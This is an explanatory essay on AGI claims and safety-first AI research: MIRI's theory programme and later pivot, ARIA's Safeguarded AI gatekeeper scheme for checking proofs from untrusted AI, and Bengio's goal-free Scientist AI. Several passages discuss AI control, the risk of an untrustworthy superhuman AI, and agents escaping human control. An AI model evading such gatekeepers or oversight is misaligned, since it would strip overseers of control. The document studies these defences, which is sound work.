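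Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the release, compared these statements with the evidence. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not a neutral judge of a rival approach, but its evaluation reports Astra's successes fully.

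The most striking of these results is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the puzzle behaves and plan a solution. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Goertzel's 2020 prediction was wrong if it meant that neural networks would stall well short of such results.

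The ARC results also give some support to Goertzel's long-standing argument that a language model needs lasting memory and other components around it. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. But Goertzel had in mind a large structured store like the Atomspace, and this software was a much simpler addition to a neural network.

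Astra scored lower on other tests, with 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, even with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's results. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Independent experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the society wrote.

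The society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or test of AGI, and that no test is generally accepted. It lists proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. More recently, Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, says that even a perfect score on it would not prove that a system was an AGI.

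Goertzel's proposal, the Robot Student Test, is also on the list. A machine would pass by enrolling at a university and earning a degree as human students do. That is at least a clear completion criterion, and the 2019–2021 milestone could have used it. By 2023, however, Goertzel thought a crisp definition of general intelligence was unnecessary, and the tests his team sketched in 2026 deliberately avoid giving a single AGI score. A profile of many abilities is probably a better guide for engineers, but people could still disagree about when the work is finished.

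## MIRI's attempt to solve alignment in theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once told the staff of Goertzel's company Webmind to stop their work, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a self-improving AI of his own. By 2013, when it changed its name to MIRI, the institute had given up building an AI and was working on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It hoped to understand how a safe AI would work before anybody built a powerful one.

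### A self-improving AI by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself, and use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He based these dates on when he thought the AI would be needed, rather than on an estimate of the work. He feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual atoms, would soon make it possible to wipe out humanity, and he wanted the AI to arrive first.

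He did estimate the early stages. They included a new programming language called Flare and an open-source core for the AI called Aicore.

| Stage | Expected time after another programmer took over Flare |
|---|---|
| First public version of Flare | 6 to 12 months |
| Flare good enough for AI work | 1 to 2 years |
| Aicore does something impressive | 2 to 3 years |
| Aicore has a substantial user base | At least 4 years |
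| Superhuman AI | About 10 years |

Yudkowsky called his development times wild guesses and thought it pointless to schedule anything beyond the first versions. The last six years in the table, which cover nearly all the difficult work, are just the time left before the deadline. He estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore.

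He found the lack of precedents encouraging. He thought Lenat's EURISKO was the only earlier attempt to design a whole artificial mind, so there was "no long history of failure to contend with". He did not count Soar, which was then about 18 years old, or Cyc, which was about 16, and a reference class that narrow will contain few examples of delay.

By September 2000, eight months into the plan, Yudkowsky had marked much of it obsolete. He now thought a small private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources, though no one had tested his original estimate of the work.

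In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he replaced the schedule with a list of undated steps. In one, programmers hand-code the AI's concept of "three billiard balls", delete it, and place the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be useful. The AI passes if it forms the concept again by itself. This is a far clearer test than "general intelligence", but without a target date, nobody could tell whether the project was behind schedule.

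Flare got further than Aicore. The Singularity Institute (2001) described it as an "annotative" language, in which programmers could attach extra information to any part of a program or its data without breaking what was already there. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki history that Issa Rice started, formal development began in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and the institute cancelled the language in 2003. By Yudkowsky's slower estimate, Flare should have been ready for AI work around then. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article, explains that the institute cancelled Flare to concentrate on "Friendly AI", its name for what people now call alignment.

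### "I'm not ready to write code"

The institute's founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, not to make it safe, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon began to doubt this, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. He still expected to start programming before long.

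Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back at his AI proposals from 1997 and seeing that, to the extent they were coherent, they would have ended in catastrophe. He had argued that the risk of a basic mistake was worth taking, but he had never really believed that such a mistake could kill everyone. He decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe. He adds that this is hard to say in AI research, where people who admit they aren't ready to write code lose a lot of status.

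The immediate task had changed from building an AI to working out a theory. Yudkowsky made this change because he had learned something discouraging about the original plan, so 2002 is not a neutral cut-off for the 2010 target.

The institute as a whole was less consistent. In 2008, the year Yudkowsky published this account, Goertzel was the institute's director of research, and it gave the grant that helped start OpenCog. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

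### The objection that faster projects would win

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the new plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He expected anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design to miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so another team would probably build one before a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first.

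Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Yudkowsky answered Legg's second point by saying that Friendliness is not a module that engineers can add to a finished AI. He saw the search for a Friendly AI as ordinary AI research with the unstable designs excluded. He also thought that researchers who kept worrying about rivals would never see what the problem required.

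Legg accepted this description and argued that it was a reason to doubt the plan. If Yudkowsky was right, one small group was attempting a harder version of the problem than everyone else, with fewer methods. So it was unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to matter. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

Another commenter asked how much safety research a team should do before building at full speed. The answer depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose an AI built today has a 40% chance of being safe, five more years of research would raise that to 90%, and a careless rival's AI has a 5% chance. Suppose also that only the first AI matters. If the rival has a 50% chance of finishing within the five years, the chance of a safe outcome from waiting is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5%, or 47.5%, which is better than the 40% from building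 now. If the rival's chance of finishing is 70%, waiting gives only 30.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful team needs a good estimate of its rivals' progress as well as its own.

Some of MIRI's supporters expected theory to be the faster approach, because people who understand a problem waste less time on ideas that merely might work. That was a reasonable hope in 2008. Since then, companies have made very capable AI systems by training large neural networks that they only partly understand, so Legg was right about which approach would be faster.

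### Can an AI trust its successor?

MIRI turned most of its attention to mathematics in 2013. It had already sold its annual conference, and it now reduced its public outreach. By the end of 2016 it had held nine workshops on logic, probability and reflection (reasoning about one's own reasoning). One of the main problems was how a self-improving AI could be sure that the improved version would still behave well.

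Imagine an AI that controls the gates of a dam above a town. It moves a gate only after proving from its axioms that the move will keep the town dry. Its makers offer to replace it with a successor that has the same axioms and rule but a faster computer. The successor is useful because it will find moves the old AI hasn't thought of, so the old AI can't check those moves in advance. It needs a general argument that the successor will make a move only if it has proved that the move keeps the town dry, and that whatever the successor proves from the axioms is true, so the town will stay dry.

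The old AI can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Both use the same axioms, so the old AI would have to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, and the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't. If □P means "the axioms prove P", Löb's theorem states that whenever the axioms prove "□P implies P", they also prove P itself. The AI can therefore show that a proof of P would be correct only when it can already prove P. If it could show this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones such as "0 = 1" or, during a flood, "the town is dry".

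The proof resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". It uses a sentence S that has "provable" in place of "true" and P in place of "Santa Claus exists", so S is equivalent to "□S implies P". The proof also assumes that the axioms prove "□P implies P".

1. If S is provable, then "□S implies P" is provable, because S is equivalent to it.
2. If S is provable, the axioms can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. So □S is provable too.
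3. Putting these together, if S is provable then P is provable.
4. By the assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
5. But that is exactly what S states, so the axioms have now proved S. By step 4, they have proved P as well.

One way around the theorem is to give the old AI an extra axiom stating that everything the successor proves is true. The successor can't have that axiom itself, or the two would again share all their axioms, and the successor's own replacement must be weaker still. An AI that starts with three such axioms can approve a chain of three replacements, but the last one can't approve any more. This approach therefore doesn't work for a machine that is supposed to improve itself thousands of times.

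Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's researchers later found partial ways round it, some of which used probabilities instead of proofs. A sceptic could reply that people appoint successors all the time without proving anything, and that today's neural networks don't choose their actions by proof either. MIRI's researchers chose to study the idealised case because they thought that if nobody knows how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. This is a good reason to do the research, but a solution to the idealised case could still be a long way from a working program.

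Löb's theorem can also help show that programs will cooperate. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper by Andrew Critch on programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two such programs would each gain by cheating the other, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both cheated. Each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will". Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so □P implies P. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so the programs cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. Critch showed that a version of this works even when the programs can search only for proofs up to a limited length, as any real program must.

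### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from these years concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Before anyone calculates the billionth digit of π, a sensible reasoner would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain this, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including this digit.

In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution based on a market. They treated a program's probabilities as prices for shares in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. If a share in each statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7" is priced at 5 cents, a trader can buy shares for a million different digits for $50,000 and collect about $100,000. Garrabrant and his colleagues called a program a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably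 fast strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that such programs exist and gave an example.

They also proved that every logical inductor learns many patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them, and that its probabilities become consistent with one another in the long run. In a certain sense, it also comes to trust its own later probabilities. This only partly answers the dam problem, because trusting a successor's beliefs is easier than trusting its actions, and a logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions. The example program is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees hold only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes.

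A buildable design would need fast methods in place of these idealised ones, a way to specify goals, and an account of how an AI should reason about a world that contains the AI itself. In 2020, MIRI was still looking for the right way to state some of these problems. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) names two new frameworks as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one describes the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. Both may be useful, but the field was still choosing its basic concepts, so it was at an early stage.

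The first of the workshops took place in November 2012, just under four years before logical induction. This is a rough guide to how long one important theorem can take, but not to how long the whole job would take, because nobody had a list of the theorems that a safe design would need.

### The change of direction in 2017

MIRI had already tried to bring its work closer to existing AI by announcing a second programme in July 2016, on aligning machine-learning systems. A year later, two of the researchers had left and a third, Critch, was on leave, so MIRI largely set the programme aside. A small theoretical group can lose a whole line of work this way before learning whether it would have succeeded.

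According to MIRI, its leaders concluded in early 2017, based on trends in AI funding and progress, that superhuman AI might arrive fairly soon. They started new projects that involved much more programming, while the older theoretical work continued. Nate Soares, then the executive director, later said the part that most excited him was the search for practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by repeated small adjustments. The team also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could make very transparent.

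Soares's July 2017 *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* helps explain why he wanted different foundations. He imagined a company that could have a self-improving neural network within a year if it ignored the risks. The company tries to add safety features and finds that the system's design doesn't allow them. In one example, the engineers stop the system from thinking about geopolitics and it stops thinking altogether, because it had been using imaginary geopolitical questions to manage one of its internal resources. Soares expected many such repairs to take months. Three five-month repairs would use up more than a year's lead over a less careful rival. He warned that the list was narrow and that the real difficulties would come earlier and be more embarrassing.

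In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which made the work almost impossible for outsiders to judge. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results, and a year later it stopped making the new projects its main effort. Soares wrote that the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some colleagues kept trying to rescue it, and others left.

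Soares also gave the schedule as a reason. MIRI thought its work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and that a team working to a deadline should switch to something with a better chance of success. Legg had raised a similar objection in 2008. MIRI's work had not necessarily slowed down, since part of the problem was that its leaders had come to expect AGI sooner.

### Money was not the main constraint

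MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, about 25 times what Yudkowsky had wanted for the first three years of his original plan. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. It first gave $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's technical research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of the logical induction paper. Two more grants, in 2019 and 2020, brought the total to about $14 million.

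Smaller donors were harder to keep. According to Timelines, MIRI's yearly fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, about $950,000 in 2018 and about $600,000 in 2019. MIRI thought its secrecy might be one of several causes of the decline, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in American tax law. In May 2021, five months after announcing the failure, it received two cryptocurrency donations worth almost $20 million.

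Goertzel could argue that OpenCog never had the money to test its design properly. MIRI could less easily argue this about its work after 2017. More money might have let it hire more researchers, but Soares did not list a shortage of funds among his possible explanations.

### From theory to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the year before, said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main hope was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Bourgon's team did not expect alignment research to be ready by then unless governments gave it more time. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with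 the change in priorities, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run.

In April 2024 Thiergart and Peter Barnett formed a new team to work on the technical side of AI regulation, and planned to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. In June the researchers working on the older theory, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue that work independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the regulation team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

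In 2026 MIRI says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem won't be solved in time at the present rate. It wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved it. MIRI used to plan on countering the danger of faster rivals by understanding the problem better than they did. Now it wants governments to restrain them, an idea that also appears in other proposals for a long pause.

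### Was the theory worth having?

The simplest reading is that alignment was much harder than MIRI had expected, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have reached this conclusion. By early 2024 both thought that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting technical alignment. MIRI's only dated plan, from 2000, was to build an AI quickly. It never published a date for finishing the theory, so nobody can calculate how much harder the work was than expected.

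Soares's three explanations also lead to very different estimates of how long a new project would take. If his team did the work badly, a better team might succeed in a similar time. If the subject is very difficult, a new team should allow longer, and if the theory was wrong, extra years won't help. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because most of the work from 2017 to 2020 remains private.

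A more generous reading is that MIRI was doing basic science, which can be valuable without a finished product. Faraday and Maxwell, for example, did their research without a schedule for creating an electrical industry. This reading fits MIRI's public mathematics well. Logical induction answered a real question, and the result will still be correct if nobody builds an AI that uses it. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy made the case for this sort of research in 2017, though he found other approaches more promising, such as training AI systems to reason as people do.

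The generous reading is less convincing for the private projects. Their purpose was to give engineers foundations they could use in time, and MIRI itself judged that they would not do so. Even the public theorems have not yet led to a design for a safe AI, and today's leading systems use the methods that MIRI had hoped to replace. A new team could save several years of work by starting from those theorems, but it would still have to find out what else a design requires before it could estimate how long one would take.

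## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Unlike MIRI's theoretical work, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with a list of parts to build and a fixed period to build them in. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the software engineer who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, and ARIA named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as scientific director.

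### A gatekeeper for the power grid

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes using a powerful AI to design control systems while trusting it as little as possible. People and AI systems together write the world model and safety specification that guaranteed safe AI requires. An AI then trains a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, and people switch the controller on only if the proof passes. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. The AI that finds the proof can be far more intelligent than a person and quite untrustworthy, because the program will still reject a faulty proof.

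One of his examples is balancing the electricity grid, which according to ARIA cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/23. Supply has to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 hertz, and a large enough fall can cause a blackout.

A much simplified grid shows what the checker does. Suppose that, according to the model, changes in demand and wind can move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz in a second. The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of normal. The AI proposes a controller that removes half of any deviation each second, and gives this proof:

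1. The grid starts within 0.2 hertz of normal.
2. If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz, the controller halves it to at most 0.1, and demand and wind add at most another 0.1. So it is still at most 0.2 a second later.
3. The deviation therefore never exceeds 0.2 hertz, which is inside the limit of 0.5.

The checker only has to confirm some arithmetic, however long the AI took to find the proof. If the controller removed just a tenth of the deviation each second, there would be no valid proof that the frequency stays within 0.5 hertz of normal, because seven seconds of steadily rising demand could push it further than that. The AI could use that case to train a better controller. A real grid has many interacting parts and its controller would be a neural network, so the proof would have to cover far more conditions.

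Dalrymple also describes a way to use a network that nobody can prove safe as a whole. Before each action, a fast checker tests whether a simple backup controller could still recover afterwards. In the example, the backup could be the rule that halves the deviation. Suppose the network proposes to save money by doing nothing for a second. If the deviation is 0.05 hertz, it can reach at most 0.15, so the checker allows the action. If the deviation is 0.15, it could reach 0.25, which is outside the range that the backup's proof covers, so the backup takes over and keeps the deviation to 0.175 or less.

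No realistic model of a grid can rule out every large shock, so a real specification would limit the probability of harm. In Dalrymple's example, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. Engineers should define "nothing" as leaving people to run the grid as they do now. If it meant leaving the grid with no control at all, the grid would fail, and even a poor controller might pass because most of the people it harmed would have been harmed anyway.

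### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was to answer a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can specify safety in the real world | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, with a checker |
| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much | A controller that outperforms uncertified rivals in simulation and has proven safety bounds |
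| Applications | Businesses would use ordinary AI instead | An organisation using a safeguarded system in practice |

ARIA would fund mathematical theory first, beginning with a £3.5 million call. The first version of the plan, from February 2024, put applications last, but Dalrymple soon moved them to second so that the tool builders would know what users needed. ARIA set aside an initial £5.4 million for teams to study possible uses and collect data, according to its late-2024 programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Two to four of these teams would later receive significant funding to apply the finished tools, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. A single organisation would do the machine learning.

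Dalrymple had learned from projects like Cyc, and wrote that people could not hard-code a language for describing the world "as the pioneers of good old-fashioned AI imagined". His theorists would design a general framework for writing models, AI systems of roughly human ability would draft the models, and experts would audit every change. This would spare the programme most of the hand-coding that occupied Cyc's staff for decades, but it also made the schedule depend on how quickly other people's AI improved.

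The programme had a larger purpose than better power grids. Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and AI developers that they could use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers until the world was safe from rogue AI. He used a simple game to show that this depended on how long it would take. Two players each choose a safe or a mainstream design. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and safe AI a 0.6% chance, but safe AI earns much less until the dangerous period ends. If that period lasts ten years and safe AI earns about 17% as much as mainstream AI during it, the first player's payoffs are:

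| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who expects the rival to choose safe AI does best by choosing it too, so an agreement could last. But if the wait were 30 years and safe AI earned only 3% as much as mainstream AI, Dalrymple's formula would give two players who chose safe AI about 0.23 each. They would get 0.28 each if both chose mainstream AI, so neither would want an agreement even if they trusted each other.

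A chart in the thesis puts the perceived time needed at 30 years. A successful programme would reduce the perceived time to 13 years and the actual time to 10. A later edition of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the chart in words. Dalrymple doesn't list tasks that add up to any of these figures. His stated target is less than 15 years, which is roughly the longest wait for which his game favours cooperation. Like Yudkowsky's date of 2010, the target is an estimate of when people would need the work, and is weak evidence of how long the work would take.

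### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a June 2025 call for proposals for the machine-learning organisation, gave detailed dates. ARIA offered £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one British non-profit that would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to raise at least another £3.6 million elsewhere and apply by 1 October. ARIA had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare proposals.

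On 28 November, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, as had measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive in general-purpose models "by default", and had told colleagues that he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the scaffolding instead.

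ARIA presents this change as good management. Dalrymple praised the agency for letting directors change course "before the picture is complete". The argument is partly persuasive. A new non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to keep up with companies spending billions, and work on specialised models might have been obsolete before it was finished. Better tools become more useful as the AI that uses them improves. ARIA also planned to release the tools as open source, so that AI companies could train their models on problems where a checker catches every false proof.

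There are some reasons for doubt. Dalrymple said that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default, which leaves open who would supply the rest. A company could build a model that writes good proofs without developing a method for training power-grid controllers that are easy to prove safe. Dalrymple had also asked in the 2024 thesis whether the programme would attract strong enough participants in Britain for this area. He attributed the expectation of selecting nobody to the pace of AI, but the strength of the applicants may also be part of the reason. The teams that spent months on proposals lost their chance of an award.

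### Cybersecurity first

In early 2026, ARIA made a second change, dropping the next round of funding for uses such as grids and supply chains but letting existing projects finish. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page in mid-2026, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. In that case, gatekeepers would have offered a much safer way to deploy it than a general-purpose chat service. But according to the page, companies did make such AI openly available.

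Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In May 2026 she published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that the programme had also changed direction because a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. It would therefore try to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. This removed the purpose of Dalrymple's game, since he had wanted the programme to make such an agreement possible.

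The three technical areas became two, tooling and applications. Dalrymple had already suggested that the first demonstration might be a verified firewall (a program that controls which network connections get through) to protect infrastructure such as power stations and water systems. Ammann also had encouraging evidence from HACMS, an American military programme in which formally verified software had withstood determined attacks.

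ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call published on 20 May, offered £20 million for this work. Three to six "blue teams" would use AI to write security software and prove its important properties. They would work in eight-week sprints. The teams would build and prove for six weeks, an independent "red team" would attack the result for one week, and the last week would be for reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. These short cycles let ARIA set harder targets as AI improves, without forecasting in 2026 what will be possible in late 2027.

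ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026 and finish them all by the end of November 2027. That is 65 weeks, enough for eight sprints without breaks. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next cut-off for blue teams. In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still said that the successful applicants to the first call would be announced "in the coming months". Some may have started work without an announcement, but a team that begins in January 2027 will have time for only five full sprints.

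### The same end date for a different goal

The June 2025 call makes it possible to compare the programme with its own milestones.

| Milestone set in June 2025 | Date | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning organisation starts work | Beginning of 2026 | Cancelled |
| That organisation approves the requirements for the tools | May 2026 | No such organisation |
| ARIA chooses two to four uses to develop into products | July 2026 | Replaced by the cybersecurity call |
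| Theorists deliver a full specification of the modelling language | September 2026 | Some theory projects closed, others still active in September |
| Developers finish the tools and hand over their maintenance | August or September 2027 | Long-term maintenance an open question in May 2026 |
| Teams deliver products or pilot deployments | End of 2027 | Verified security software due in November 2027 |

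The theory entry is the hardest to judge. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* described the intended output as a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. It marked several projects as closed, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI promoted in 2020. A closed project may have finished, so its status doesn't show whether the theorists met their deadline.

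The programme's forecast completion date has hardly changed. The four-year budget of 2024 implied an end around late 2027 or early 2028, the 2025 call gave the end of 2027, and Ammann kept that date. But the result due by then has changed from an AI controller working in critical infrastructure to security software with machine-checked proofs, so finishing on time in 2027 would not show that the original plan could have been finished in four years. Its machine-learning work never got past the proposal stage.

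ARIA's reasons for the pivot give mixed evidence on how hard the original goal was. It stopped the machine-learning work because it expected much of that work to become easy, but it turned away from gatekeepers for all advanced AI partly because the politics had become harder. It would therefore be misleading to treat the original programme as a failed attempt or to assume that it was on course to succeed.

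ARIA and MIRI both changed course because AI was advancing faster than their leaders had expected. Unlike MIRI, ARIA still believed in its methods and expected better AI to make them cheaper, though Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because he thought AI would change society sooner. ARIA's assumptions about outside progress held for less than two years of a four-year programme, which is a warning to anyone planning similar work.

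### Can anyone write the specification?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that faster AI would not help much if people couldn't describe the real world accurately enough for the proofs to apply to it. Nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the real world, so he is extremely sceptical that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that practising engineers have understood for decades.

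Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much a safety guarantee depends on the model behind it. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong in each period, a controller with a flawless proof has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe for n periods. Suppose engineers think their grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the proof then guarantees safety with a probability of about 99.1%. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the hourly chance of error would have to be about 1 in 88 million, or one error in 10,000 years. Testing could hardly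 establish an error rate that low, so the guarantee would rest largely on the engineers' confidence in their model.

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original paper had already given several answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. An AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, which suggests that good enough models are possible. Every safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

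The point about assumptions is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because his alternative depends on assumptions too. The point about dangerous plans is weaker, because an AI may predict the world well using knowledge that nobody can read, and an auditor needs a model that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour and proving the system safe in every case. On a power grid, engineers could assume that customers may use any amount of power up to some maximum. The proof would then cover every level of demand up to that maximum, but operators would probably have to keep more power stations in reserve.

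This is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper ranks specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in every context). A frequency limit for a grid belongs around level 3, with other hand-written rules for limited properties, while a general assistant would need a specification much closer to level 7.

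Dalrymple chose his applications with this in mind. He wanted problems that scientists already understood and could predict, and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. Success with a power grid would have been valuable but would have done little to answer Dickson's doubts about the largest threats from AI.

Cybersecurity is easier to specify in some respects, because software can receive only bits and engineers can in principle describe everything it might do with them. To keep the problem this simple, ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or use physical side effects of the hardware. It cites an estimate that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even for these, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete or may not cover every route of attack,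 so it wants a red team to attack software that has already been proved to meet its specification. The blue teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so if an attack succeeds, outsiders should be able to find out which assumption was wrong.

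## Scientist AI, cognitive emulation and a proposed twenty-year pause

Yoshua Bengio, whom ARIA named scientific director of Safeguarded AI, also has his own safety-first design, called Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Conjecture, an AI company, had proposed a different design, called cognitive emulation, in 2023. Neither proposal included a completion date. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan, asks governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined) for twenty years, so that researchers have time to learn how to build AI safely. The plan does not include a design for such AI.

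### Predicting without wanting anything

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI is likely to escape human control only if it is intelligent, can act on the world and has goals. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals. It would also have very little scope to act, because it would only answer each question with a probability and would keep no memory between questions.

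Language models learn from text that people write for their own reasons. Suppose a seller's website states that a herbal pill cures insomnia. A language model trained on that page becomes slightly more likely to write that the pill works. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that this website made the claim on a certain date. The AI would treat whether the pill works as a separate unknown and consider other explanations for the claim, such as the seller's wish to make money. Bengio's team calls this step contextualization. Cyc's builders also found that they had to record the context of each assertion, but LawZero wants software to do it for a whole training set.

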